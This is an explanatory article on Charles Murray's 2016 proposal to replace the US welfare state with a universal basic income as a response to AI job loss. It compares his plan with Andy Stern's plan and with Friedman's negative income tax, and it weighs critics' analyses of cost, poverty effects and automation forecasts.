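# Charles Murray and the 2016 basic income debate over AI job loss

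## The revival of basic income in 2016 and Murray's part in it

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every adult, or to every person, with no work requirement. In 2006 Charles Murray, a libertarian political scientist at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, proposed one for the United States in a short book called *In Our Hands*. Under his plan, the federal government would close its welfare programs and give the money to citizens as a yearly grant. The book drew little notice, mostly from people on the left who already followed the subject, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Case for Free Money* (2018). In 2016 Murray reissued it with a new justification. He now believed that artificial intelligence would bring technological unemployment, which is lasting job loss caused by machines or software taking over paid work.

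Murray was already famous, and to many people notorious. In *Losing Ground* (1984) he had argued that federal antipoverty programs made poverty worse. *The Bell Curve* (1994), written with the psychologist Richard Herrnstein, caused a long controversy over its claims about race and intelligence, and in *Coming Apart* (2012) he described the decline of marriage, work and community among working-class white Americans. He was one of the best-known opponents of welfare, so his support for sending everybody a check was striking. In 2016 journalists, think tanks and conference organizers cited it as a sign that basic income appealed to both right and left.

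### The events of 2016

The year's events began in Silicon Valley on 27 January, when Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator and now head of OpenAI, offered to fund a study that would give a group of Americans enough money to live on for five years, without conditions. In *Basic Income*, Altman (2016) wrote that he was "fairly confident" that the country would adopt some version of the policy "as technology continues to eliminate traditional jobs" and creates great new wealth. He also argued on moral grounds that real equality of opportunity was impossible without a guaranteed income, and that in fifty years it would seem ridiculous that fear of hunger had once been used to motivate people. He admitted that there was little data, and he wanted to know whether recipients would play video games or make new things, and whether they would create more economic value than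 they received.

Y Combinator followed this up on 31 May with *Moving Forward on Basic Income* (Altman, 2016), a post signed by Altman and two colleagues. It announced a pilot in Oakland, California, and named as research director Elizabeth Rhodes, who had just finished a doctorate in social work and political science. The pilot was meant to prepare for a larger study by working out how to pay people, collect data and draw a random sample. Participants would keep the money whatever they did, even if they stopped working or moved abroad. Matt Krisiloff, one of the organizers, told Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Y Combinator Wants to Test a Revolutionary Economic Idea*, that fewer than 100 people would take part, for six to twelve months. Altman and his colleagues conceded that a national basic income looked "fiscally challenging today", but argued that the technology that replaced jobs should also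 produce an abundance of resources and lower the cost of living. Both the need for a basic income and the means to fund it therefore depended on the same forecast about technology.

Three days later, on 3 June, the *Wall Street Journal* printed Murray's essay "A Guaranteed Income for Every American". Its subtitle, as recorded in a notice by the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an association of researchers and advocates, described replacing the welfare state with a yearly grant as the best response to "a radically changing U.S. jobs market" and a way to revive American civic culture. Murray insisted that the grant replace all other transfer payments, including Social Security and Medicare, the public pension and health insurance programs for older people. If the government added a basic income to the existing system, he wrote in a passage that The Washington Times later quoted, it would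 be "as destructive as its critics fear". This condition separated him from most people on the left who used the term "basic income", because they meant a payment on top of existing benefits.

On 5 June, Switzerland voted on a constitutional amendment that would have obliged the federal government to pay every resident an unconditional income. The text left the amount and the source of the money to parliament, according to the Swiss government's page on the "Unconditional basic income" initiative. The government and parliament opposed the amendment because they expected some people to stop working, foresaw large cuts or tax rises, and thought a basic income could never fully replace the existing social security system. About 76.9 percent of voters rejected it, as the German broadcaster DW reported in *Swiss voters reject 'basic income'* (2016). Many Swiss conservatives opposed it partly because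 it would have come on top of existing programs, according to MIT Technology Review's *Basic Income* (2016). Murray had made the same objection two days before the vote.

Two American books on basic income came out in June 2016. Hachette Book Group released *Raising the Floor*, by the former union president Andy Stern, on 14 June, and AEI's press issued the new edition of Murray's *In Our Hands*, now with a grant of $13,000 a year. Stern and Murray met on 4 October at a forum on both books at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Cato asked in its notice whether the two could find a cross-partisan consensus for a new approach to social welfare.

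### Stern's plan and the forecasts behind it

Stern led the Service Employees International Union, one of the largest unions in the United States, until 2010. He came to basic income late and partly by chance, when a research assistant put some material on his desk. "I'd run out of ideas about how to help workers," he told Dougherty (2016), in *Libertarians and Laborites Find Agreement...On a Guaranteed Monthly Income?* Unions were losing members and spent most of their effort on defense, and Stern doubted that they could regain their old role.

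He proposed $1,000 a month for every American aged 18 to 64. People over 65 whose Social Security pension came to less than that could switch to the basic income. The law professor Daniel Hemel reviewed Stern's book together with Murray's in September 2016, and Hemel, in *Bringing the Basic Income Back to Earth*, worked out the bill. With 194 million adults in the age range, the plan would cost more than $2.3 trillion a year before counting anyone older. Stern offered a menu of ways to pay:

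- ending "all or some" of 126 federal welfare programs, which together cost about $1 trillion a year
- ending all or some of the $1.2 trillion a year in federal tax breaks
- a tax on financial transactions
- possibly a value-added tax of 5 to 10 percent
- possibly a yearly tax of 1.5 percent on personal wealth above $1 million

About a quarter of the $1 trillion in the first item was Medicaid and the children's health insurance program, but Stern told Hemel on Twitter that health care was "too complicated to cash out". Without those programs, the saving falls to roughly $750 billion.

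Hemel also objected to how Stern's plan treated single parents, because it paid nothing for children. A single parent with two children would receive $12,000 a year. The same family might already receive about $4,500 in food assistance, up to $5,572 from the earned income tax credit (a wage supplement for low earners) and $2,000 in child tax credits, slightly more in total than Stern's payment. If the government abolished those programs to fund the plan, some of the poorest families would be worse off. Hemel thought this was easy to fix. For the same total cost, the government could pay $724 a month for every person under 65, including children, and the family of three would receive $2,172 a month.

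Stern's sense of urgency came from forecasts of automation. He relied heavily on a 2013 estimate by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of computerization. Frey and Osborne picked out the occupations they were most confident a computer could take over, then used an algorithm and Labor Department data to assign probabilities to the rest. They estimated which jobs employers could automate "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Hemel pointed out that Stern went further and predicted "disaster" for the 47 percent. In interviews Stern also cited a McKinsey finding that existing technology could automate 45 percent of the work Americans do. His favorite example was trucking. In *Money for Nothing* (Partridge 2016), he said that self-driving vehicles threatened 3.5 million drivers and, after them,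 the 6.8 million people who worked in repair shops, rest stops and motels.

Stern was more careful in places than his critics allowed. In *Here's Why Everyone Should Get a Basic Income*, an extract from the book, Stern and Kravitz (2016) granted that nobody could predict exact numbers or give a timetable. They used "jobless future" to mean an economy with perhaps tens of millions fewer jobs, in which much of the remaining work would be part-time or precarious. A good part of their case would stand even if the forecasts failed. They quoted the activist Timothy Roscoe Carter, who had called a basic income "the ultimate permanent strike fund", and argued that workers who could afford to stay home could demand better pay.

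### Murray as evidence of cross-party support

Writers began to list Murray among supporters of basic income before his essay appeared. In the spring of 2016, *Time to take Basic Income seriously*, from Brookings, reported that the idea was gaining ground among libertarians at Cato, "social conservatives like Charles Murray" and left-wing writers such as Matt Bruenig and Elizabeth Stoker, then turned to Stern's forthcoming book. A New York Times columnist, in *Why a Universal Basic Income Will Not Solve Poverty* (2016), used Stern as the example of support on the left and Murray as the example on the right. After the Swiss vote, a second Brookings article, *Money for nothing*, paired Murray with the British economist Anthony Atkinson and remarked that this "surprising alliance alone makes it interesting". The last two pieces both argued against basic income, and citing Murray had become a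 standard way for opponents as well as advocates to introduce the subject.

To advertise a session with Stern, the Aspen Institute, which runs an annual festival of public talks, said that Martin Luther King, Charles Murray, Robert Reich and Milton Friedman had all supported universal basic income. But the four men did not all support the same policy. King saw a guaranteed income as a way to end poverty. Friedman, the free-market economist, proposed a negative income tax, which pays only people who earn below a set level. Reich, who had been labor secretary under President Clinton, endorsed Stern's book, arguing that technology would leave Americans with too little purchasing power to keep the economy going. Murray wanted to abolish Social Security, which Stern's plan kept.

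Reporters liked the unusual mix of supporters. Dougherty wrote of "odd alliances between laborites and libertarians" and listed Murray after Friedman and Friedrich Hayek in a line of libertarian supporters. In March 2017, *Cash Handouts for Everyone* (Levinson 2017), a book review in the *Wall Street Journal*, introduced the supporters as technophiles like Elon Musk, libertarians like Murray, and Stern. But reporters could make the point without Murray. Partridge described an "unlikely alliance" of right and left, Silicon Valley and the Rust Belt, and used Friedman and Michael Tanner, the Cato scholar who moderated the October forum, as the conservative examples. The Washington Examiner reported, though, that Tanner called himself "skeptically sympathetic" and thought a basic income far too expensive to be practical.

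These lists are good evidence that people with opposed politics spoke well of something called basic income, but weak evidence that they would have backed the same bill. In 1970, majorities of both parties in the House of Representatives passed President Nixon's plan for a guaranteed income for families, but the plan died in the Senate. Hemel blames the Democratic chairman of the finance committee, who feared that it would encourage "indolence", while Dougherty writes that Democrats wanted a bigger payment.

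### What the allies wanted from it

At the Cato forum, Murray described his aim as a "grand bargain with the Left". In the recording that the Cato Institute (2016) released on 20 October, he told libertarians that no advanced Western democracy will ever give up large transfer payments. He argued that libertarians should therefore accept heavy spending on the disadvantaged, and that the left in return should give up the state's attempts to "stage manage people's lives". He said the plan had "not a snowball's chance in Hell" of passing in the form he wanted, but gave two reasons for promoting it. One was the coming loss of jobs, on which he believed he and Stern agreed. The other, probably the main one, was the revival of civil society. He imagined a man who drinks up his monthly check with ten days left in the month. The government will not help him, so he turns to his girlfriend, his parents,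 his neighbors or the Salvation Army. They feed him, but they know another check is coming, and they tell him to get his act together.

That scene is close to what Stern disliked. "Murray seems to want to teach poor people a lesson," he wrote in *Raising the Floor*, in a passage the Washington Examiner quotes. Stern was more permissive. He expected some recipients to become more responsible and others not to, and thought that was "just fine", because people who are free to choose behave differently from one another. Otherwise the two men promised nearly the same things. Both expected a basic income to let people leave bad jobs, start businesses and get out of relationships in which a partner controls the money. They disagreed about which programs should go, who should pay, and whether the payment was supposed to improve anyone's character. Murray told the Examiner that political feasibility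 was not his job, while Stern hoped to back sympathetic candidates in the primaries for all 535 seats in Congress by 2020.

Y Combinator wanted to run an experiment first. Altman and his colleagues described basic income as a floor above which people could earn as much as they liked, and Krisiloff hoped that this and the smaller bureaucracy would appeal across the political spectrum. They took no position on whether a basic income should replace Social Security or Medicare, the question that mattered most to Murray. *Why Silicon Valley is embracing universal basic income* (2016), a critical article in The Guardian, nevertheless put the technology investors and the conservatives in one camp. According to the article, both would pay for the checks by stripping welfare from the poor, and the technology companies would gain a "consolation prize" to offer the people whose work they had disrupted.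 The charge fits Murray's stated plan much better than it fits Altman's posts, in which he and his colleagues said they did not yet know how to fund a basic income.

Murray and Stern knew each other professionally. They talked before going on stage at Cato, held other friendly debates, and in March 2017 argued on the same side in a public debate in New York. In the transcript from Intelligence Squared U.S., *The Universal Basic Income is the Safety Net of the Future* (2017), Murray introduces Stern as his partner. Stern also shared a platform with Y Combinator's Rhodes at a 2016 conference that O'Reilly covered in *Is it time for a universal basic income?* Murray's link with Y Combinator is much weaker and consists of other people's articles and programs that mention both. One example is the longer text of the Aspen notice, which the podcast directory Chartable reproduces. Altman's two posts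 do not mention Murray.

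## How Murray's grant works and how it differs from Friedman's negative income tax

The lists of supporters that circulated in 2016 often put Murray next to Milton Friedman, and Murray did start from Friedman's idea. In the 2006 edition of *In Our Hands*, he traces it to a 1946 article against the minimum wage by the economist George Stigler. Stigler mentioned in passing a suggestion from Friedman, then a young colleague, that the government could pay poor people the difference between their earnings and a decent income. Friedman formally proposed the negative income tax in the early 1960s, as a replacement for all income transfers. Murray drafted his own version in the late 1980s but could not make it affordable. He returned to it in 2003, when the government had far more money.

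### Friedman's formula and the experiments of the 1970s

Under a negative income tax, a person who earns less than a set break-even level receives a fraction of the shortfall:

payment = t × (B − y)

Here y is the person's earnings, B is the break-even level and t is the rate. Someone with no earnings receives the guarantee, t × B. With a break-even level of $20,000 and a rate of 50 percent, the guarantee is $10,000. Each dollar of earnings reduces the payment by 50 cents, so the payment reaches zero when earnings reach $20,000.

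Choosing the rate is difficult. Stigler's version amounts to a rate of 100 percent, so a person gains nothing by taking a job that pays less than the guarantee. A rate of 25 percent would let workers keep more of their pay, but it would raise the break-even level for the same $10,000 guarantee to $40,000, so many more people would qualify and the program would cost more.

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers tested negative income taxes by randomly assigning families to different income guarantees. The Institute for Research on Poverty at the University of Wisconsin helped run the trials in New Jersey and in rural areas. It later published an essay by Murray (2006), *A plan to replace the welfare state*, with a note on this history. According to the note, the negative income tax inspired welfare plans by Presidents Nixon and Carter, and the earned income tax credit is a more recent version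 of the same approach.

Murray considers the results disappointing. His book *In Our Hands* reports that recipients worked substantially less, the youngest most of all, and that at most sites more of their marriages broke up than in the control group. He also argues that the experiments departed from Friedman's plan because they added the payments to existing benefits. In his 2016 *Wall Street Journal* essay, he calls the tested scheme a "bastardized version" of the idea (the blog post *It Represents Our Best Hope To Revitalize American Civil Society* reproduces the essay's opening). He rejects the experiments as a test of Friedman's plan but still accepts them as proof that a simple floor under incomes discourages work.

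### The terms of the grant

Murray presented his grant as a variant of the negative income tax that would repair this fault. Every citizen would receive it from the age of 21, in monthly deposits to a bank account, and part of it would have to go to health insurance. Above a certain level of earnings the government would take back some of the money through a surtax, but never more than half. Murray changed the amounts between the two editions of his book:

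| | 2006 edition | 2016 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly grant | $10,000 | $13,000 |
| Portion for health care | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Earnings at which the phase-out starts | $25,000 | $30,000 |
| Earnings at which the phase-out ends | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Smallest grant | $5,000 | $6,500 |

The 2016 figures come from Hemel, who cites them by page. Some later accounts differ. In the Economic Strategy Group paper *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges* (2019), the economists Melissa Kearney and Magne Mogstad describe the grant as falling from $13,000 to $6,500 at earnings of $50,000. This combines the 2016 edition's payments with what is probably the 2006 cutoff.

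Only the recipient's own earnings would affect the size of the grant. A wife with a small income would receive the full grant however much her husband earned, and two people would not lose any of their grants by marrying. The grant would continue until death, but parents would receive nothing for their children.

### Effects on work

Other taxes aside, a person who earns $15,000 a year, about the pay of a full-time minimum-wage job, has a shortfall of $5,000 under the negative income tax described above and receives half of that, ending up with $17,500. Under Murray's 2016 terms, the same person keeps the whole wage and the whole grant, which makes $25,000 in cash plus $3,000 for health insurance. Taking the job therefore adds $7,500 to the person's income under Friedman's scheme and $15,000 under Murray's.

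Murray thought that people whose earnings had reached $30,000 would keep working because quitting would cut their cash income from $40,000 to $10,000. "I'm luring them into work until they can't quit," he told the conservative commentator Bill Kristol in *Charles Murray II* (2016). The phase-out would begin gently, with a charge of perhaps $50 at earnings of $31,000.

The surtax would have to become much steeper after that. The economist John Cochrane's *Universal Basic Income* (2016) put it at 11.6 percent and called this a much smaller disincentive than many current programs create. Cochrane assumed that the grant would fall by $3,500, apparently by comparing the $6,500 minimum with the $10,000 in cash. But the full grant is $13,000, so it would fall by $6,500 over $30,000 of earnings, which makes the average surtax nearly 22 percent. With the 25 percent income tax and 16 percent payroll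 tax that Cochrane adds, a worker in this range would lose about 63 cents of each extra dollar, before state taxes. Few people would give up a steady job over that, but some might turn down overtime or a promotion.

Every basic income has some form of this problem. *Universal Basic Income and Marginal Rates* (2016), a post on a tax blog, points out that phasing out benefits for the poor acts as a very high tax on their wages. If the government stops phasing them out, it has to raise the money by taxing income elsewhere. Murray placed most of the burden on income above $30,000 and protected people who were just starting to work.

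A guaranteed income may also reduce work because people with money can afford more free time. In a PBS interview, *Libertarian Charles Murray* (2014), Murray considered young people who pool their grants, rent a house on a remote beach and spend their lives surfing. He responded, "so what?" Many people had already dropped out of the workforce, he said, and the grant would improve matters by showing others that they could have a middle-class life if they combined it with some work.

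### What the grant would replace

The government would pay for the grant by closing nearly every program that transfers money or services to particular groups. Hemel's summary of the book and the list in the *Journal* essay include:

- Social Security and unemployment insurance
- Medicare, Medicaid, the children's health insurance program and the subsidies under the Affordable Care Act
- cash welfare, Supplemental Security Income for poor people who are old or disabled, the earned income tax credit and the refundable part of the child tax credit
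- food stamps, school lunches and federal housing assistance
- Pell grants for college students
- agricultural subsidies and corporate welfare

An appendix adds smaller items, among them refugee assistance and the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund.

Murray gave a financial reason for the replacement condition in *Guaranteed income as a replacement for the welfare state* (2008), arguing that no country could afford a large guaranteed income on top of its current welfare programs. But he thought an add-on basic income would do harm even if the money were available. It would keep what he saw as the defects of the current system, including officials who manage people's lives and rules that reward people for gaming them, and "add on just a whole bundle of cash", as he told PBS. It would also defeat his social purpose, because people who ran out of money could still turn to a government agency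 instead of to those around them.

Cochrane liked the exchange in principle but doubted that it would last. He argued that voters would still see disabled people who needed more than $10,000, or homeless children whose father had spent the check on drugs, and would demand programs to help them. Murray had foreseen something like this in 2006 and proposed a constitutional amendment to forbid federal, state and local governments from giving benefits to some citizens but not others.

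Support for old age and illness was the hardest for the grant to replace. In his 2006 essay, Murray imagined someone investing $2,000 a year in a stock index fund from age 21 to 66. He assumed a real return of 4 percent, slightly below the return in the worst 45-year period in the history of the American stock market. The fund would grow to about $253,000 and buy an annuity of about $20,500 a year. This works for someone who saves every year, but Murray's 2016 terms did not require anyone to save, so Cochrane suggested putting part of the grant into a compulsory savings plan.

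Murray argued that an insurer could sell a basic lifetime health policy for around $3,000 a year if customers started paying at 21. In *Wall Street Journal hires crackhead to analyze the economics* (2016), the blogger Philip Greenspun objected that Medicare already spent more than $10,000 a year on each beneficiary, and he doubted that the plan could work unless American health costs fell by more than half. Murray told Kristol that he was willing to compromise on medical care and discuss the rest of the plan without it. That is a large concession, because much of the money for the grant comes from the Medicare and Medicaid budgets.

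### The cost

In 2006 Murray calculated that his plan would at first cost about $355 billion a year more than the existing system. He expected it to become the cheaper of the two in 2011, because spending on pensions and health care was rising quickly, and to cost about half a trillion dollars less by 2020. In the 2016 essay he claimed that the plan would have saved about $200 billion in 2014 and would save nearly $1 trillion in 2020, about twice his 2006 forecast for that year.

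He has given different accounts of the crossing point. In 2014 he told PBS that 2011 had been right, and he repeated this in the March 2017 debate. The preface to the 2016 edition says he was two years off, because the recession and stimulus spending had brought the crossing forward to 2009. Recession spending is a weak basis for calling a permanent program affordable, but his larger claim is that the grant's cost would rise slowly, since it depends mainly on the number of adults, while the cost of the programs it replaced would rise steeply. Much of the projected saving therefore comes from holding the health payment down while medical costs grow. Jason Furman, who had been President Obama's chief economist and opposed Murray in the 2017 debate, warned that plans that abolish health programs and index the payment to general inflation leave recipients with less coverage over time.

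Furman and Murray also gave very different totals. According to Hemel, Murray's 2016 edition puts the cost at slightly more than $2.5 trillion a year. Furman said that Murray's plan and Stern's would each cost about $1.8 trillion, but did not explain the calculation on stage. The most likely explanation is that they counted different things. Henderson (2023), in *Chris Freiman's Unpersuasive Case for a UBI*, puts the number of eligible adult citizens at about 206.8 million. At $13,000 each, the grant would cost nearly $2.7 trillion before the phase-out, not far above Murray's total. Counting only the $10,000 in cash gives about $2.07 trillion, which the phase-out could bring close to Furman's number.

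Even a correct total can mislead, because programs with different totals can have the same effect on incomes. Econlib's *The hardest problem in public policy* explains that a payment that shrinks with earnings and a universal payment funded by an income tax can leave everyone with exactly the same income. If the government sends $10,000 to the worker who earns $15,000 and then taxes those earnings at 50 percent, the worker still ends up with $17,500, as under the negative income tax, but the government has spent $10,000 instead of $2,500. For this reason, the basic income scholar Karl Widerquist prefers to estimate net cost. In *The Cost of Basic Income* (2017), he models a payment of $12,000 per adult with a 50 percent tax rate. A single adult who earns $24,000 would pay back the whole amount in tax, so the net cost of including that person would be zero.

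Furman also estimated how much money cutting existing programs would free for a basic income. Closing the bureaucracy behind unemployment insurance, food stamps, housing vouchers and similar programs would free only $150 per person, leaving $9,850 of a $10,000 grant unfunded. Abolishing every income support program outside Social Security would save about $300 billion, enough for $1,500 per person. These figures weaken the case for Stern's plan, which Murray had agreed to defend that evening, more than the case for Murray's own, which would also use the money from Social Security and Medicare.

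The stronger objection to Murray's plan was about who would lose. Intelligence Squared U.S. recorded Furman saying that a 90-year-old would lose relative to a 45-year-old and, in most such plans, families with several children would lose relative to childless households. The unemployed would also lose, and some people on $90,000 would do better than today while some on $30,000 would do worse.

Murray answered that he objected to making poor people spend their lives "supplicating bureaucrats" for bits and pieces of help, and that the expense of the bureaucracy had never been his objection. He accused his opponents of thinking they knew best how to dole out benefits. "Give them the damn money," he said. Furman replied that some of the paperwork is useful. He said officials ask how many children a family has so that they can pay larger families more, and that more unemployed people find work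 when officials check that they are looking for it.

### The civic argument

Murray cared more about reviving civil society than about any saving. He argued that because everyone would know that everyone received the grant, the relatives, neighbors or church that fed a man who had spent his check on drink could refuse to treat him as helpless and could demand that he change.

The same knowledge would give other people a claim on the money. A woman could tell the unemployed boyfriend who lives with her to pay part of the rent or leave. If a young man fathered a child and walked away, a judge could take child support from his account before he saw the deposit, and his friends would notice. Murray calls the resulting expectations the Doolittle Effect, after the character in *My Fair Lady* who comes into money and then finds he has to get married.

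Murray expected millions of such encounters to rebuild the habits and associations that the welfare state had weakened. Before the New Deal of the 1930s, fraternal organizations such as the Odd Fellows had millions of members and provided a kind of social insurance. Murray argued that people stopped doing this work when the government told them it would do it for them. He thought they would start again if the responsibility came back to them, and that their children would learn generosity by practicing it.

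Hemel pointed out a gap in this reasoning: if government insurance drove out private help, a basic income might do so too, because it is also government insurance. Murray never explains why it would not. Jared Bernstein, Furman's partner in the debate and a former adviser to Vice President Biden, called Murray's picture of civil society a fantasy. By Bernstein's figures, the existing programs were already lifting about 40 million people out of poverty. Cochrane observed that places where many people live on government checks are generally not happy.

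In the debate, Murray said that even an ideal trial would tell us little, because people who know the money will stop after five years behave differently from people who can count on it for life. He is probably right, but that leaves the central claim for his plan without any direct test.

### A single parent with two children

Murray also claimed the grant would end involuntary poverty. Hemel checked this with the supplemental poverty measure, which counts income after taxes and benefits and subtracts what a family pays for medical and child care. In 2014 the threshold for a single parent with two children in rented housing was $24,216. A parent who worked 40 hours a week all year at the federal minimum wage would fall $10,290 short of it after payroll taxes. With Murray's $10,000 in cash, the family would still be $290 below the threshold.

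That is before the family pays any medical or child care bills. In Illinois, a catastrophic health plan for three people cost more than the $3,000 Murray set aside and had deductibles of several thousand dollars. The family would also lose Medicaid and federal help with child care. The food assistance and tax credits that Hemel counts for such a family come to about $12,000 a year, more than the cash from the grant. Hemel concludes that Murray's plan would probably make poverty worse for single-parent families.

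When people complained about the size of the grant, Murray usually answered that they could pool their money. He told Kristol that someone who tried to live alone on $10,000 would have "a pretty grubby existence", but two people together would have $20,000 and three would have $30,000. He most wanted to encourage pooling through marriage. He wrote that a man on $15,000 might think differently about marrying if the new family's income would be at least $35,000.

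Hemel doubted that many more people would marry. Angela Rachidi, Murray's colleague at AEI, puts the average marriage penalty from the earned income tax credit at less than $1,000 for low-income couples. The economist Hayley Fisher estimates that a penalty of that size lowers the chance of marriage by about two percentage points. Abolishing it would affect hundreds of thousands of children, but it would not give marriage the "renewed meaning and vitality" that Murray predicted. These studies do not measure the effect of an extra $10,000 for each partner, which is the main part of Murray's argument. The experiments of the 1970s did provide extra income, and by Murray's own account, more separations followed.

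Pooling gives little help to a parent living only with two children, because children receive no grant. Hemel would have included children, but Murray left them out because he did not want the government to reward people for having them. Under his plan a baby would cost the mother money instead of bringing in new benefits, and he told Kristol that this "gets those incentives right". In the 2017 debate he conceded that single mothers receive the largest benefits under the present system and would be about as well off under Stern's plan, which paid $12,000 and left Medicaid in place. His own plan paid $10,000 in cash and abolished Medicaid.

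## Murray's argument that AI would take skilled jobs, and the replies

Murray designed his grant about ten years before he offered it as an answer to artificial intelligence. Whether AI was likely to destroy jobs in the way he described is therefore a separate question from whether his plan would help if it did.

### How the rationale changed between 2006 and 2016

When Murray presented the plan in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2006, he began with the federal budget. Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid took 9 percent of GDP, and he warned that they would take 28 percent in 2050 if past growth continued. His larger subject was how people in rich, secure societies could live meaningful lives. He argued that a lucky minority find meaning in a vocation, but that most people find it in the ordinary events of family and community life, and that the welfare state had taken over too much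 of what people used to do for one another. The only labor market trend he mentioned was "the falling value of a strong back" and the rising value of brains, which he expected to benefit people who worked with their heads and eventually create a class society.

His reasons had hardly changed by April 2014, when he spoke to PBS. Asked whether growing inequality had revived his enthusiasm for the idea, Murray said that every reason he had seen in 2004 was now more urgent, and he talked about the cultural isolation of the social classes from one another. He did not mention AI or automation, and he brought up joblessness only as an excuse ("There's no job out there") that people could no longer use once they had a monthly check. He thought the rising cost of the welfare state would eventually persuade both left and right to adopt a guaranteed income, though probably not within ten years.

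Two years later, Murray put AI before civil society in his argument. In the opening of his June 2016 essay, which *It Represents Our Best Hope To Revitalize American Civil Society* reproduces, he calls a basic income "our only hope" for dealing with "a coming labor market unlike any in human history". *Something for Nothing* (2016), a hostile article on the conservative site The Patriot Post, quotes more of the argument. Murray predicted that "entire trades and professions will be mere shadows of what they once were". He knew the standard reply, that people had worried about machines destroying jobs since the Luddites and had always been wrong, but he thought the case for "this time is different" had "a lot going for it".

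Some of Murray's first serious readers paid little attention to this part of his argument. Hemel read Stern as arguing from robots and Murray as arguing from the damage done by the present welfare state. Cochrane's reply to the essay, which Chicago Booth Review also published, does not discuss AI. He worried that a grant would weaken the case for removing rules that keep people out of work, such as occupational licensing and high minimum wages for beginners.

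The plan is also poorly suited to its new purpose. Murray's examples assume that jobs are available. If his minimum-wage worker loses the job to software, that person's cash income falls from $25,000 to $10,000, with no unemployment insurance. The generous phase-out does not help someone who cannot find work. Mass unemployment would also raise the plan's cost, because more people would earn too little to lose any of the grant, and it would reduce tax revenue from wages.

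### The argument of August 2016

Murray set out his forecast in detail in an interview for Conversations with Bill Kristol, taped on 1 August 2016, after explaining the anger of the white working class. *Coming Apart* had compared roughly the top 20 percent of white Americans with the bottom 30 percent. He told Kristol that he had also charted the half in between, and that marriage and work had declined there too, though less steeply than at the bottom. He predicted a "massive hollowing out of jobs" over the next 10 to 15 years, in the middle class as well as the working class, and feared that AI would push this decline further up the social scale.

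Murray's first example was job losses that had already happened among travel agents. In the 1990s he traveled a lot and always used a travel agent, whose job took research and judgment and probably paid well. He stopped around 2003, when Expedia and the United Airlines website became good enough. He had looked up the number of travel agents and believed it had fallen by more than a third since the turn of the century.

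The second example was Go, a board game with so many possible positions that experts had expected computers to take another ten years to master it. That spring AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind subsidiary, had beaten one of the world's leading players in four games out of five. Murray was impressed by the method. As he described it, the developers gave the program the rules and some games by senior players, and it then played millions of games and learned how each move changed its chance of winning. He asked Kristol to imagine the same approach in medical diagnosis and in "all sorts of jobs" in which people make a limited number of difficult judgments.

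Murray was right that software would soon take on work that requires judgment, but AlphaGo's self-play at a board game was weak evidence for it. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play against itself as often as it likes and score every game. There is no equally quick and exact way to test a doctor's decisions. Furman makes a similar point about deep learning, the technique behind AlphaGo, in *Should We Be Reassured If Automation in the Future Looks Like Automation* (2019), the written version of his case. He says the technique was powerful, but developers had to adapt it to each application. The AI systems that later became useful in offices learned mostly from enormous amounts of human writing.

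Kristol raised the usual objection that new jobs replace old ones. Murray admitted that the people who say this "have the advantage of having been right for 200 years", but he replied that in the past one could see where the new work would come from. When cars replaced carriages, somebody had to drive and repair the cars. He said that when vehicles drive themselves, "probably within the next 10 years", some four million people would lose their jobs, and he found it much harder to see what they would do next. He added that Google, Apple and Microsoft had produced wonderful things without creating many jobs.

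Murray's argument is weakest where it relies on his difficulty in naming the jobs that would replace those lost, because people in the past could not foresee new jobs either. In the 2017 debate, Furman pointed out that 70 percent of Americans once worked on farms and that fewer than 2 percent now feed the country. A nineteenth-century farmer who heard this forecast would not have known where everyone else would work. Murray's difficulty is therefore weak evidence that new jobs will not exist. He needed to show that machines would also do those jobs, a stronger claim that he did not develop.

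Murray predicted that people with an IQ of 135 or more would "make out like a bandit", and that very conscientious people would also prosper, though less. He drew on the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that families would still want humans to look after their children and elderly parents. Murray thought women had a large statistical advantage in this kind of work, so working-class men would lose out again.

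### The 47 percent and 9 percent estimates

According to The Patriot Post, Murray cited two estimates of the share of American jobs at risk in his June essay. One was 9 percent, from a study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the other was Frey and Osborne's 47 percent, which Stern also used. About 150 million Americans were working at the time, so the estimates ranged from roughly 14 million to 70 million jobs.

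The estimates differ mostly because Frey and Osborne judged whole occupations. If they rated accountants as automatable, they counted every accountant's job as at risk. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016) looked at the tasks that make up each job and allowed for differences between workers in the same occupation. An accountant who spends half the week advising clients is harder to replace than one who mainly checks ledgers. They found that an average of 9 percent of jobs were automatable across 21 countries, ranging from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

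Neither figure is a forecast of unemployment, since employers might adopt the machines slowly or use them to change what workers do instead of cutting jobs. But in the 2017 debate, Stern told the audience that, according to Oxford University, 47 percent of all American jobs "will be lost".

The estimates also gave little support to Murray's most distinctive claim, that skilled office workers would suffer most. Furman reports that in the OECD study, 44 percent of jobs held by people without a high school diploma were highly automatable, compared with 1 percent of jobs held by college graduates. The White House Council of Economic Advisers, which Furman then chaired, sorted Frey and Osborne's occupations by pay and found that 83 percent of those paying less than $20 an hour were at risk, but only 4 percent of those paying more than $40. Murray could have answered that Frey and Osborne's list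 of the most clearly automatable occupations included accountants, auditors and judicial law clerks. Overall, though, both studies found the most risk among the kind of workers he had worried about in 2006, those who relied on physical strength.

Those studies relied on assumptions about what machines do poorly that are now out of date. Furman wrote in 2019 that humans kept a substantial advantage in tasks requiring creativity, social intelligence or general intelligence, and that machine translation could not come close to a good human translator. Much of this no longer holds, because language models are now strong at writing, programming and analysis. A low risk score given to a graduate job in 2016 is therefore no longer good evidence that the job is safe.

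### The debate of March 2017

Furman had been answering the AI argument since the month after Murray's essay. The Washington Examiner's *Obama adviser warns that robots could worsen inequality* (2016) reported that he rejected both the very pessimistic and the very optimistic views of automation in a speech at New York University on 7 July 2016. In an extract in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, he saw "little reason to believe" that AI would affect the economy very differently from earlier technologies. His December slide presentation, *Is This Time Different?* (Furman, 2016), showed newspaper stories about machines taking jobs from 1935, 1960, 1980 and 2016, followed by a chart of the unemployment rate, which had no clear trend over the whole period.

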